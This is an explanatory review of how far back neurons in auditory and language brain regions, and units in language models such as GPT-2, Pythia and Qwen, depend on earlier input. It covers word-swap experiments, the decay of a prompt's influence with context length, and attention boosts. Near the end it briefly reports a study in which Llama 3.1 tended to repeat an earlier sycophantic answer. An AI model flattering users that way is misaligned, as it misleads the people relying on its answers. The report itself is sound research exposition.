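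They then stretched and compressed speech and ferret calls by a factor of two without changing the pitch. A neuron that integrates over one syllable or one call should have a longer window when the sound is slower. The windows stayed almost the same at every speed.

Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time*, found the same in people. They played a spoken story to 15 patients at two speeds, one three times as slow as the other. Windows tied to phonemes or words, which they call structure-yoked, would have tripled in length at the slower speed. The median window lengthened by only 0.06 octaves, or about 4 percent, and the change was no larger in regions far from primary auditory cortex. They call windows that keep nearly the same length time-yoked.

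They also showed that their method can detect structure yoking by running the same analysis on DeepSpeech2, a neural network trained to transcribe speech. Its early layers had time-yoked windows and its later layers increasingly structure-yoked ones, while an untrained copy showed no such transition. Slower speech slowed the response in every layer, trained or not, because a slower input produces a slower response even through a fixed window. In a simpler analysis, this slowing would have looked like a longer window.

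### Language regions with windows of one, four and six words

These auditory windows last a fraction of a second, too short to hold most sentences. *Neural populations in the language network differ in the size of their temporal receptive windows* (Regev, Casto and colleagues, 2024) studied the regions that respond to language itself, using electrode recordings from 22 patients. The patients saw sentences and strings of invented words, one item at a time. Six of them also saw both lists of unconnected words and sentences whose content words were invented.

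The electrodes in those six patients fell into three groups. In the first, activity rose and fell with each word and did not differ reliably between sentences and word lists. In the third, it climbed slowly over the whole eight-word sentence and stayed much lower for word lists. The second group was in between. To estimate window sizes, Regev and colleagues simulated a signal with one pulse per word, smoothed it with bell-shaped curves of different widths, and chose the width that best matched each electrode. The average window was about one word in the first group, four in the second and six in the third. Electrodes with four-word and six-word windows were interleaved throughout the language regions.

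This is weaker evidence than temporal context invariance provides, because nobody changed an earlier word and measured the effect on a later response. The estimate comes from how smooth the response is, and activity could climb through a sentence for other reasons, such as growing effort. Eight-word sentences are also too short to establish windows much longer than the ones found. In the other 16 patients, the one-word and six-word groups appeared again, but the four-word group did not reliably reappear.

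The windows spanned about the same number of words whether the words appeared every 450 or every 700 milliseconds. This suggests that window length in language regions depends on the number of words, unlike in auditory cortex, where it depends on time. But only three patients saw words at each rate, so Regev and colleagues leave the question open.

### The same sentence after a different past

Differences in attention could also explain the scrambled-story results of Lerner and colleagues. Listeners may pay less attention to a scrambled story, which may make responses less reliable in higher regions even if those regions integrate nothing over time. Chien and Honey (2020), in *Constructing and Forgetting Temporal Context in the Human Cerebral Cortex*, tested this by following the response from moment to moment within a sentence.

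One group of people heard a story intact and another heard it scrambled, so the same sentence followed different ones in each group. At each moment, Chien and Honey correlated the spatial pattern of brain activity between the groups. If a region's response depends on the recent past, the correlation should start low and rise as the groups hear more of the same input. If the groups differ only in attention, it should stay level. The correlation rose in almost every region. The alignment time, at which a fitted S-shaped curve reached half its maximum, was about 4 seconds in early auditory regions and 10 seconds or more in some higher ones. Part of each alignment time comes from the slow blood-flow signal, which carries over from one sentence into the next, but this can't explain why some regions took several seconds longer than others.

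They also ran the comparison in reverse, to see how quickly the groups' responses separated when a shared passage was followed by different ones. A simple model of integration updates a stored context $C$ with each new input $x$:

$$C_{t+1} = \rho\, C_t + \beta\, x_t$$

With a large $\rho$ and a small $\beta$, the stored context is slow to reflect new input and equally slow to lose the old. But the regions that were slow to align were not slow to separate. Chien and Honey conclude that a region can drop its earlier context quickly when surprising input arrives. If so, no single window length describes the region, because how far back its response depends on the past varies with its most recent input.

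Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) transferred the design to a language model in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*. The model was an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Khandelwal and colleagues studied. The researchers took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and split each at a comma followed by "and". The network read the second part, the shared continuation, after either the original first part or one of 30 random passages from elsewhere in the novel.

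For each unit, they plotted the average absolute difference in activation against the number of shared words read so far, fitted an S-shaped curve, and recorded how many words it took for the difference to fall by half. This took less than 3 words in about 70 percent of the 635 units they analysed, and more than 7 in about 13 percent. A unit that other researchers had already linked to syntax had a timescale of about 7 words. Timescales measured on Wikipedia text were similar, with a correlation of 0.82.

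These figures are far below the roughly 200 tokens of useful context that Khandelwal and colleagues measured, but the two results don't contradict each other. A few slow units may be enough to preserve a rough topic, and some units still showed a large difference after more than 20 shared words. The half-fall time also doesn't count any difference that remains afterwards. The short timescales apply within a sentence; when the earlier passage ended in a full stop, most units showed little dependence on it.

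### The word-swap procedure

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows…*, changed one word at a time instead of a whole passage. They worked mainly with the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a passage of text. They used 600-word sequences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English, and removed all punctuation and capital letters.
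2. Hide one word and have a second language model rank the words that could fill the gap. Replace the original with one of the five most probable alternatives.
3. Run the original and the changed passage through the model under test, and record each unit's activation at every position.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two activations at each distance $\Delta$ after the swapped word, and average over many passages and swaps.

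For one unit, with $I$ passages and $K$ swaps in each,

$$\theta[\Delta] = \frac{1}{IK}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\,a_i[k+\Delta] - a_i^{k*}[k+\Delta]\,\Big|$$

where $a_i[j]$ is the unit's activation at position $j$ of passage $i$, and $a_i^{k*}[j]$ is its activation when word $k$ has been replaced. Units differ in how large their activations are, so each curve is divided by its value at the swapped word itself, which was always the largest:

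$$\theta_{\text{norm}}[\Delta] = \frac{\theta[\Delta]}{\theta[0]}$$

Probable replacements keep the text natural, whereas an absurd word could disrupt the model's processing in ways that ordinary text does not. The words after the swap stay the same, so the curve measures only direct influence on a continuation that a person wrote to follow the original word.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere fitted seven formulas to the curves and compared the errors on data they had held back. The best at every layer was a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

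$$\theta_{\text{norm}}[\Delta] \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

The exponential part shrinks by the same factor with every additional word, so it soon becomes negligible. The power-law part shrinks by the same factor each time $\Delta+1$ doubles, so it fades ever more slowly. The parameter $c$ is the share of the power law at distance zero, and larger values of $a$ and $b$ mean faster fading. In GPT-2, the median $c$ rose with depth while $a$ and $b$ fell:

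| Parameter | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, share of the power law | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) |
| $a$, power-law exponent | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) |
| $b$, exponential rate | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) |

These medians come from different layers, so a worked example has to combine them into one typical early window and one typical late window. For the late window at a distance of 10 words, the formula gives 0.274 × 11<sup>−0.512</sup> + 0.726 × e<sup>−6.97</sup> = 0.080 + 0.001 = 0.081. The other values are:

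| Distance in words | Early window | Late window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.0093 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.00097 | 0.026 |

A swapped word loses 94 percent of its effect by the next word in the early window, but keeps more than half of it in the late window. At 100 words, 2.6 percent of the effect remains in the late window, about 27 times the early value. The late value of $b$ comes from a middle layer, but this hardly matters beyond the first few words because the exponential part has almost vanished by a distance of 10.

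Effects as small as 2.6 percent could add up to a large total because there are many distant words. In a 600-word passage, if the effects of separate swaps simply added up, words at least 100 back would account for just over half of the total in the late window and about a tenth in the early one. Skrill and Norman-Haignere report a similar result for GPT-2's last layer, where the power law contributes 20 times as much to the window's total as the exponential does, despite having a smaller share at distance zero. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up, and they may partly cancel or repeat one another.

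The late exponent of about 0.5 also isn't directly comparable with exponents for the model's output. Divergences grow roughly with the square of a small change, so an effect that fades with an exponent of 0.5 when measured in the units could fade with an exponent of 1 when measured as a divergence.

The researchers repeated the analysis on LLaMA, which is much larger than GPT-2 and trained on more data. The same mixture fitted best, and windows again lengthened in later layers. This time they lengthened mainly because the power law's share of the mixture grew, while $a$ and $b$ changed comparatively little. RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, had symmetric windows with similar trends.

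In a GPT-2 with random weights, the window was flat at every layer, apart from a spike at distance zero. The spike probably comes from the connections that pass each position's own vector directly to the next layer. So before training, GPT-2 responds about equally to words at all distances within the passage, and training makes it favour recent ones. Xiang, who swapped whole prompts instead of single words, measured some fading in untrained models, but it was slower than in trained ones.

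### Windows that follow sentences

An average over positions can't show whether a window has a fixed length. A unit might always respond to the last ten words, wherever the sentence began, which Skrill and Norman-Haignere call position-yoked. Or it might be structure-yoked and respond to everything since the start of the current sentence, whether that is three words or thirty. Both kinds of unit could produce the same $\theta[\Delta]$.

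To separate them, the researchers joined five unrelated sentences of exactly 12 words each, again without punctuation or capitals, using only single-token words. They chose the swaps so that the distance between the old and new words' initial vectors was about the same at every position. Then they recorded the average effect for each pair of positions, with $\Theta[j,k]$ as the effect at word $j$ of swapping word $k$.

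Suppose they swap word 13, the first word of the second sentence, and measure the effect at word 18. Then they swap word 12, the last word of the first sentence, and measure it at word 17. The distance is five words both times, but only the second pair crosses a sentence boundary. A position-yoked unit should show the same effect in both cases, and a structure-yoked unit a smaller one across the boundary. Their measure adds up such differences at each distance within a sentence's length:

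$$\delta[k] = \sum_{\Delta=1}^{11} \Big(\Theta[k+\Delta,\,k] - \Theta[k-1+\Delta,\,k-1]\Big)$$

The result was close to zero everywhere except at sentence boundaries in the later layers. The median at these boundaries rose from 0.003 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.074 in its last. LLaMA and RoBERTa showed a similar increase, and the untrained GPT-2 showed none. In GPT-2, the effect also appeared with sentences of 8 and 36 words, and with six-word noun phrases in place of sentences. The windows in the later layers align only partly with sentence boundaries, since swaps in an earlier sentence still had some effect.

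Joining unrelated sentences exaggerates the drop, because the subject changes at each boundary and the earlier text is less relevant. In natural paragraphs the drop was somewhat smaller. The researchers also tested passages of three paragraphs and found that the drop was no larger between paragraphs than between sentences. However, ChatGPT wrote those passages, and the topic did not always change at a paragraph break.

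The finding is harder to reconcile with the results of Liu and Ding, who also tested GPT-2. In their experiment, the drop at sentence boundaries almost disappeared when they deleted the last punctuation mark, but Skrill and Norman-Haignere still found a drop after deleting all punctuation. Liu and Ding measured the model's predictions after damaging all the text outside a recent stretch, whereas Skrill and Norman-Haignere measured internal units after changing a single word. Perhaps later layers partly detect a boundary from the words alone, but the effect on predictions is small without the punctuation mark. Nobody has made both measurements on the same text.

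A large change in activity at a boundary is not in itself evidence of a structure-yoked window. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that a language model's hidden states change most from one word to the next immediately after a sentence boundary, where the next word is also hardest for the model to predict. Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues warn that brain responses can change at a boundary even if the window does not, because many features of the input change there. Only altering the earlier text can show whether the window itself has changed.

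A text-only language model has no clock, so its nearest equivalent to time is position in the text. If we treat position as time, GPT-2's early layers resemble auditory cortex, where windows have a fixed size, but its late layers don't resemble any part of auditory cortex measured so far. However, the recordings that established time yoking could only characterise windows shorter than a second. The brain regions whose responses depend on whole sentences or paragraphs of a story lie outside auditory cortex, and their windows may well follow structure, as a tentative result from Regev and colleagues suggests.

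Another apparent difference is that auditory windows end sharply, while those of language models have long tails. The methods could explain part of this difference. Temporal context invariance can miss a thin tail, and the Gamma distribution fitted to the brain data cannot describe a power law. Skrill and Norman-Haignere say that little is known about which formula best describes windows in the brain.

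### From units to behaviour

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the LLaMA model from early 2023. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the word-swap procedure on a current model, or on the chat transcripts and code that such models usually handle. Six hundred words is about 800 tokens, a small fraction of what an agent reads in a long task. Extending the late window to 50,000 words would give a value of about 0.001, but nobody knows whether the curve keeps its shape that far.

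Changing a single word also underestimates how much a model depends on a distant passage. If an opening paragraph mentions four times that the patient is a child, replacing one mention leaves three others that give the same information. The average effect of replacing ordinary words is a poor guide to the effect of replacing "never" with "always" in an instruction.

A changed unit need not change the output either, because later layers may not use the difference. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with long strings of symbols as prompts. Changing 5 percent of the symbols left the most likely next token the same in all but two of the models, though the probabilities may still have shifted. Changes near the end of the prompt had the most effect.

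The closest recent measurement at the output comes from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026). It concerns chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer. The researchers suppressed one reasoning step instead of swapping a word, and measured how much this changed the model's predictions over a later step $j$:

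$$D(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t \in T_j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{clean},t}\,\|\,p_{\text{suppressed},t}\big)$$

Here $T_j$ is the set of token positions in step $j$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They compared versions of a model at three stages of post-training, the further training that follows learning to predict text. In every version, more than 91 percent of adjacent pairs of steps exceeded a threshold of 0.01. Among pairs at least 11 steps apart, the share was 17 percent after the first stage, 25 percent after the second and 26 percent after the full training. Dependence therefore fell sharply with distance, as in the word-swap curves, but a sizeable minority of distant steps still had a measurable effect. Early steps mainly affected the reasoning close to them, and the steps just before the answer had the largest direct effect on it.

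All these measurements hold the later text fixed, so they leave out the influence that earlier text has by changing what the model writes later. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that the first token of a model's reasoning affects how long the reasoning becomes, even if the token's meaning is unrelated to length. The effect continues past the early text that the token leads to.

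## How a prompt's influence fades as text accumulates

An instruction is usually a whole passage at the start of the context, so its influence may fade differently from that of a single swapped word. Xiang replaced entire prompts and measured the effect on hidden states up to 2,048 tokens later. Xiang also derived a limit on this effect from the arithmetic of attention.

### The prompt offset

Xiang takes two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, and puts the same human-written continuation $c$ after both. At $t$ tokens past the end of the prompt, the two runs have different hidden states in layer $l$. The difference is the prompt offset:

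$$\Delta_l(t;c) = h_l(t \mid x', c) - h_l(t \mid x, c)$$

Here $h_l(t \mid x, c)$ is the hidden state at that point when $c$ follows the prompt $x$, and $\delta_l(t)$ is the length of the vector $\Delta_l$.

An observer can tell which prompt came first only if the offset stands out from the variation that different continuations cause. Xiang therefore runs each pair of prompts with several continuations and computes a signal $S$ and a noise $N$:

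$$S_l(t) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_c\,\Delta_{l,j}(t;c)\big)^2}{\sigma_{l,j}^2}, \qquad N_l(t) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\mathrm{Var}_c\,h_{l,j}(t \mid x, c)}{\sigma_{l,j}^2}$$

The sums run over the $d$ numbers in a hidden state, and $\mathbb{E}_c$ and $\mathrm{Var}_c$ are the mean and variance across continuations. Dividing by $\sigma_{l,j}^2$ puts all the numbers on one scale. If switching prompts raises one of these numbers by 2 whatever text follows, the average shift is 2 and counts toward the signal. If the switch raises the number by 2 after half of the continuations and lowers it by 2 after the rest, the average shift is 0 and adds nothing to the signal.

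Both quantities roughly follow power laws, $S \propto t^{-2\alpha}$ and $N \propto t^{-2\beta}$. Because the signal is a square, the consistent part of the offset itself fades as $t^{-\alpha}$. Xiang found $\beta$ close to zero in every model except an untrained Qwen, so the decay exponent $\alpha$ alone describes how quickly the prompt becomes undetectable. The main measurement has four steps:

1. Collect 100 pairs of prompts of each of four kinds: a sentence with one word changed, a paraphrase, a French translation, and two unrelated sentences.
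2. Put the same eight Wikipedia passages after both prompts of a pair.
3. Average the offset over 16-token windows that end 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 1,024 tokens after the prompt (2,048 for Qwen).
4. Compute the signal in each window and fit a straight line to it on log-log axes. The exponent $\alpha$ is half the downward slope.

With only eight continuations, random shifts don't average out exactly, and squaring the remainder always gives a positive number, which would make the fading look slower at long distances. Xiang avoids this by multiplying the offsets from two different continuations instead of squaring the average offset. Labelling each window by its last token rather than its centre also distorted the result, raising the exponents by 0.05 to 0.10.

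### A fixed prompt's share of attention

The theoretical argument starts from attention scores, the numbers $s$ that softmax turns into attention weights. Each layer normalises its hidden states before it computes scores, which fixes their length, and the weight matrices don't change while the model runs. Every score therefore lies between some $-B$ and $B$. For a token at distance $t$ from a prompt of $P$ tokens, the numerator below has $P$ terms of at most $e^{B}$ and the denominator has $P+t$ terms of at least $e^{-B}$:

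$$\text{prompt's share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} \;\le\; \frac{P\,e^{2B}}{P+t}$$

As text accumulates, $P$ stays the same and $t$ grows, so the prompt's largest possible share eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Xiang calls this dilution. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) contains an earlier version of the argument, in which attention weights must spread out as the number of items grows if scores have fixed limits.

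If every attention score is equal, a prompt of $P$ tokens receives $P/(P+t)$ of the attention after $t$ further tokens. A 500-token prompt then receives 500/10,500, or 4.8 percent, after 10,000 further tokens, and 0.5 percent after 100,000.

### Relay through later tokens

The prompt can also affect the current token through the tokens in between. In the first layer, each later token's hidden state picks up a little information from the prompt, so it differs between the two runs even though the token is the same. In the second layer, the current token attends to these slightly altered hidden states. Xiang calls this relay. It still counts as direct influence because the text is the same in both runs.

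Under uniform attention, the token at distance $j$ carries a difference proportional to $P/(P+j)$ after one layer. Averaging over all of these tokens gives

$$\frac{1}{P+t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\frac{P}{P+j} \;\approx\; \frac{P}{P+t}\,\ln\frac{P+t}{P}$$

One relay therefore multiplies the direct share by $u = \ln\frac{P+t}{P}$, and a path through $k$ relays multiplies it by $u^k/k!$. The next table continues the 500-token example and assumes that every layer passes the difference on at full strength.

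| Path from the prompt | After 10,000 tokens | After 100,000 tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.048 | 0.0050 | 9.6-fold |
| One relay | 0.145 | 0.026 | 5.5-fold |
| Two relays | 0.221 | 0.070 | 3.2-fold |

Each relay makes the fading slower. A model with $L$ layers allows at most $L-1$ relays, because no later token differs before the first layer has run. For non-uniform attention, Xiang bounds the offset layer by layer. The offset at one layer is at most a constant times the sum of three things: the offset at the same position one layer earlier, the average offset of all later tokens up to that point, and the prompt's diluted share. Applying this $L$ times gives the conditional no-hair theorem:

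$$\delta_L(t) \;\le\; C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

The constant $C_L$ depends on the model's weights, but not on $t$ or $P$. The theorem's name alludes to black holes, which keep only a few properties of whatever formed them. The theorem assumes that the later text is the same. A similar bound holds for the total variation between the two next-token distributions. The proof requires hidden states to stay away from zero before normalisation, which Xiang checked on sequences with up to 1,024 tokens of continuation. The proof doesn't cover models whose layers attend only to a recent window of tokens.

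Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, independently derived the same logarithms for untrained networks with uniform attention. After $H$ attention layers in these networks, a token at relative position $x$ (0 at the start of the text and 1 at the end) has influence $\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$. The end of Xiang's prompt is at $x = P/(P+t)$, so $\ln\frac{1}{x}$ is the same $u$ as before.

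### Why the bound is uninformative for trained networks

The theorem shows that, with the later text fixed, the prompt's influence eventually vanishes, but it gives no useful bound for a trained network at the lengths Xiang measured. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. For a model with 12 layers, a 30-token prompt and 1,000 later tokens, the right-hand side would be about three trillion even if $C_L$ were only 1, and it would not fall below 1 until about $10^{21}$ tokens.

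The constant is also large. In the dilution step, the factor $e^{2B}$ can be replaced by $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the gap between a token's highest and lowest attention scores. In an untrained Pythia-160m, the median gap is about 2. After training, it is 17 to 18 in the first three layers and larger in the deep ones. A gap of 17 gives the highest-scoring token about 24 million times the weight of the lowest. A head with such a gap could keep most of its attention on the prompt for a very long time without violating the bound. Xiang estimates that the bound becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{D}$, which is about 700 million tokens for a 30-token prompt and a gap of 17.

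The measured exponents of trained models therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem. The theory does better on untrained networks. With one fitted number per layer, the exact solution for uniform attention closely reproduces the curves of an untrained Pythia-1b, but the same relay model fails in the first layers of an untrained Qwen.

### The measured exponents

| Model | Weights | Layer 1 | Middle layer | Last layer measured |
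|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Untrained | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | Trained | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | Untrained | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b | Trained | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Untrained | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Trained | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Xiang gives decay exponents for the deeper layers of roughly 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. Between 16 and 1,024 tokens, an exponent of 0.36 leaves 22 percent of the offset, while 0.66 leaves 6 percent. Training therefore makes the prompt's influence fade faster. The trained values are not far from the exponent of about 0.5 for single-word swaps in GPT-2's last layer.

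Relay explains the slow fading before training. In the untrained Pythia-160m, the relayed part accounts for 73 to 97 percent of the late squared offset beyond layer 1, and in the deepest layers it hardly fades. Between roughly 0.3 and 1 billion training tokens, the relayed part began to fade and $\alpha$ in layer 11 rose from 0.41 to 0.68. In the finished model, the direct and relayed parts partly cancel, so their separate rates no longer explain how fast the total fades.

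The size of the change made little difference to how fast its effect faded. In layer 11 of the trained Pythia-160m, the exponent $\alpha$ was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. The effects of translations (0.65) and paraphrases (0.59) faded somewhat more slowly. A larger change leaves a larger offset, so it takes longer to fade to a given level. At an exponent of 0.7, an offset ten times as large takes 27 times as many tokens to fall to the same level.

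The later text also affects how the prompt's influence fades, at least after training. When Xiang replaced the Wikipedia passages with Wikipedia sentences in random order, $\alpha$ fell by 0.09 to 0.18 in the deeper layers of the trained Pythia-1b but didn't change in the untrained Pythia-160m. A trained model may attend less to the prompt when the later text is coherent, because more of the recent text is relevant, but Xiang didn't test this.

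In the trained Qwen models, the prompt's influence faded more slowly toward the end of the range. Between the last two windows, at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, the local exponent was only 0.23 to 0.57 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.38 to 0.53 in most layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Xiang ruled out sampling bias, concentrated attention on the prompt's first token, and headings or breaks in the continuation as causes. In the first layer of the smaller model, attention to the prompt follows $1/t$ on average but swings about 30 percent above and below it, and the slowdown coincides with one of these swings. The cause in the deeper layers is less clear. The exponent matters for extrapolation because, of the offset remaining at 2,000 tokens, 10 percent would be left at 100,000 tokens with an exponent of 0.6, and 21 percent with an exponent of 0.4.

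These models are small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the prompts average only about 30 tokens, whereas an agent's opening instructions can run to thousands. Under uniform attention, a prompt's share of attention halves when the later text is as long as the prompt, so a 3,000-token prompt would need 100 times as much later text as a 30-token one to fall to any given share. The untrained Pythia models behaved this way in their first layer, but the untrained Qwen model did not. Nobody has checked whether this scaling holds in a large trained model.

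A prompt's position at the start of the text could also slow its fading. Chowdhury's formula, which assumes uniform attention, gives the earliest tokens much more influence than those in the middle. With three attention layers, a token 5 percent of the way into the text has about 19 times the influence of one halfway through. Trained models don't have uniform attention, but Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues measured the influence of input tokens in pretrained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) and often found a U-shaped profile, with more influence at the start and end than in between. A curve for prompts at the very start may therefore overestimate the influence of an instruction that arrives midway through a long task.

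### Poems rescored under different prompts

In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured this fading using a model's output probabilities. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals from the prompt "Please write a poem about…", and recorded the probability of each token as the model wrote it. Then they fed each poem back to the model after a different prompt, either a reworded request for a poem or a request to rate one, and recorded the probabilities again.

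The average absolute change in probability was 0.010 for the reworded request and 0.034 for the request to rate. It shrank over the course of the poem, and Marklová and colleagues fitted the decline from token 10 to token 100 with an exponential and a floor:

$$y = a\,e^{-bx} + c$$

They chose this formula because they assumed that each new token removes a constant fraction of the prompt's remaining influence. For the request to rate, the fit gave $y = 0.0427\,e^{-0.0083x} + 0.0016$. If the floor $c$ (here 0.0016) were real, some influence would remain however long the text became, which would contradict Xiang's theorem for any model it covers.

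The data don't establish a floor, since the 95 percent interval for $c$ ran from 0 to 0.0165. When Marklová and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 combinations of a writing prompt and a rating prompt, the interval reached zero for five of them. The half-life of the fading part ranged from 12 to 77 tokens. One combination used the same two prompts as the first experiment, but its estimated floor was 0.018, about 11 times higher than the first estimate. The researchers call the behaviour of these parameters relatively chaotic.

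A hundred tokens is also too short to tell an exponential from a power law. The curve $0.235/\sqrt{20+x}$ has no floor and falls with an exponent of 0.5 at long distances. I​t stays within about 6 percent of the first fitted curve over the whole range of the data, but the two separate soon afterwards:

| Tokens into the poem | Exponential with floor | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
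| 50 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0074 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0023 |

So the two studies don't conflict at the distances both cover, and they also measured different things. Xiang averaged shifts in hidden states, with continuations unrelated to the prompt. Marklová and colleagues recorded probabilities for a poem on the prompt's topic, where the prompt might stay relevant for longer. Their measure can also shrink regardless of the prompt if the poem's later tokens are easier to predict from the earlier ones, which leaves their probabilities less room to change.

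In EuroLLM-9B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the curve for rating prompts fell toward the curve for reworded requests, as in Llama, but in gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the two curves stayed apart up to the end of the poems. Rescoring a text of several thousand tokens with the same models would show whether the gap lasts.

### Giving the prompt extra attention

If dilution causes the fading, restoring the prompt's share of attention should stop it. Xiang tested this by adding $s\,\ln\frac{P+t}{P}$ to the score between each later token and nearly every prompt token. For the 500-token prompt with a strength of $s = 1$, the added term after 10,000 tokens is $\ln 21$, which multiplies a token's weight by 21 before normalisation. Under uniform attention, this would raise the prompt's share from 4.8 to 51 percent, and the share would still be near 50 percent after 100,000 tokens.

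In the untrained Pythia-160m, this lowered $\alpha$ in layer 11 from 0.35 to 0.06. In the trained model Xiang compared it with an equally strong boost to a different passage, the start of the continuation:

| Strength $s$ | $\alpha$, prompt boosted | Perplexity | $\alpha$, other passage boosted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

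A boost calibrated separately for each attention head stopped the fading entirely, but raised perplexity by at least 140 percent. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading. This is convincing for untrained networks, where attention is nearly uniform, but in a trained network, enough extra attention might offset fading from any cause, including heads that have learned to prefer recent text.

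The boost also affects whether a model follows instructions. It made the chat-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B stay in French far more often. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 84 percent to between 94 and 100 percent. A constant boost of the same average strength worked as well as one that grew with the text. Both results come from single replies that Xiang forced to a fixed length. In eight-turn conversations, the gains were too small to be statistically significant.

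As a side effect, the share of outputs whose second half discussed the model's instruction rose from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. Much of this discussion was filler, written after the model had finished its story but still had to reach the required length.

### Small direct effects with large consequences

An average over all later positions can hide a few where early text still has a strong effect. *Beyond the Opening* demonstrates this with three reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their reasoning tends to be long when it starts with "Okay" or "Alright" and short when it starts with "To" or "First". The researchers took the first 200 tokens of a long piece of reasoning, changed only the first token, and let the model continue.

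When "To" replaced the opening token and the other 199 tokens stayed the same, the smallest model's remaining reasoning on school mathematics problems fell from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy dropped only from 88.6 to 86.3 percent, so the edit hadn't simply broken the reasoning. The effect was much weaker on programming tasks, where the remaining reasoning was 5 to 13 percent shorter across the models.

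The researchers then computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions under the two openings at every position. The most sensitive 10 percent of positions accounted for 69 to 82 percent of the total divergence. Blocking attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions reduced the difference in reasoning length by 51 to 96 percent. Blocking it at every third position reduced the difference less, even though this affected more positions. A small average influence is therefore weak evidence that an early token no longer affects behaviour, because a few decisions, such as whether to check the answer again, may determine much of what follows.

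### Influence carried by the text

In Xiang's free-writing test, the prompt's language was the only property that could still be identified from the generated text. But the hidden states did not retain the language especially well. When the continuation was held fixed, $\alpha$ for a change of language was 0.54 to 0.65 in the deeper layers of the trained Pythia-160m, close to the 0.61 to 0.69 for a changed word.

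A hint about the answer to a question can affect a model's answer directly or through the reasoning the model writes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimates the size of both effects within one task. Reasoning written with the hint present shifted the answer significantly even when it never mentioned the hint, partly by making the other answers less likely.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies in a conversation affect its final answer. They used five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and tasks whose requirements a simulated user reveals over several messages. After each conversation, they kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across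 2,973 conversations.

The gain might have come from the shorter contexts, so Li and colleagues also repeated the placeholder until it was as long as the original reply. On the subset where they tried both placeholder lengths, the gains were nearly identical (0.069 and 0.068). The content of the earlier replies therefore affected the outcome.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given in a single message. In 64 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, though most individual replacements changed nothing. The 64 percent is probably too high for conversations in general, because the researchers had selected conversations with poor results, and with about six replacements in each, some would improve by chance.

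*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) finds a related effect from the previous exchange by fixing the current question and varying what came before it. Llama 3.1 tended to repeat an earlier refusal or sycophantic answer, but showed little tendency to repeat a hallucination.

Text can also keep affecting a model's output after it has left the context. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, had GPT-4o-mini extend its own text for 30 steps, inserted a foreign passage partway through, and grouped the later texts into clusters by similarity. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, the inserted passage had usually dropped out by the end. A 400-token insertion still moved 36 percent of runs out of their original cluster and left them outside it at the last step. When the loop kept the full history, the figure was about 50 percent for 400 tokens and 75 to 80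 percent for 1,500.

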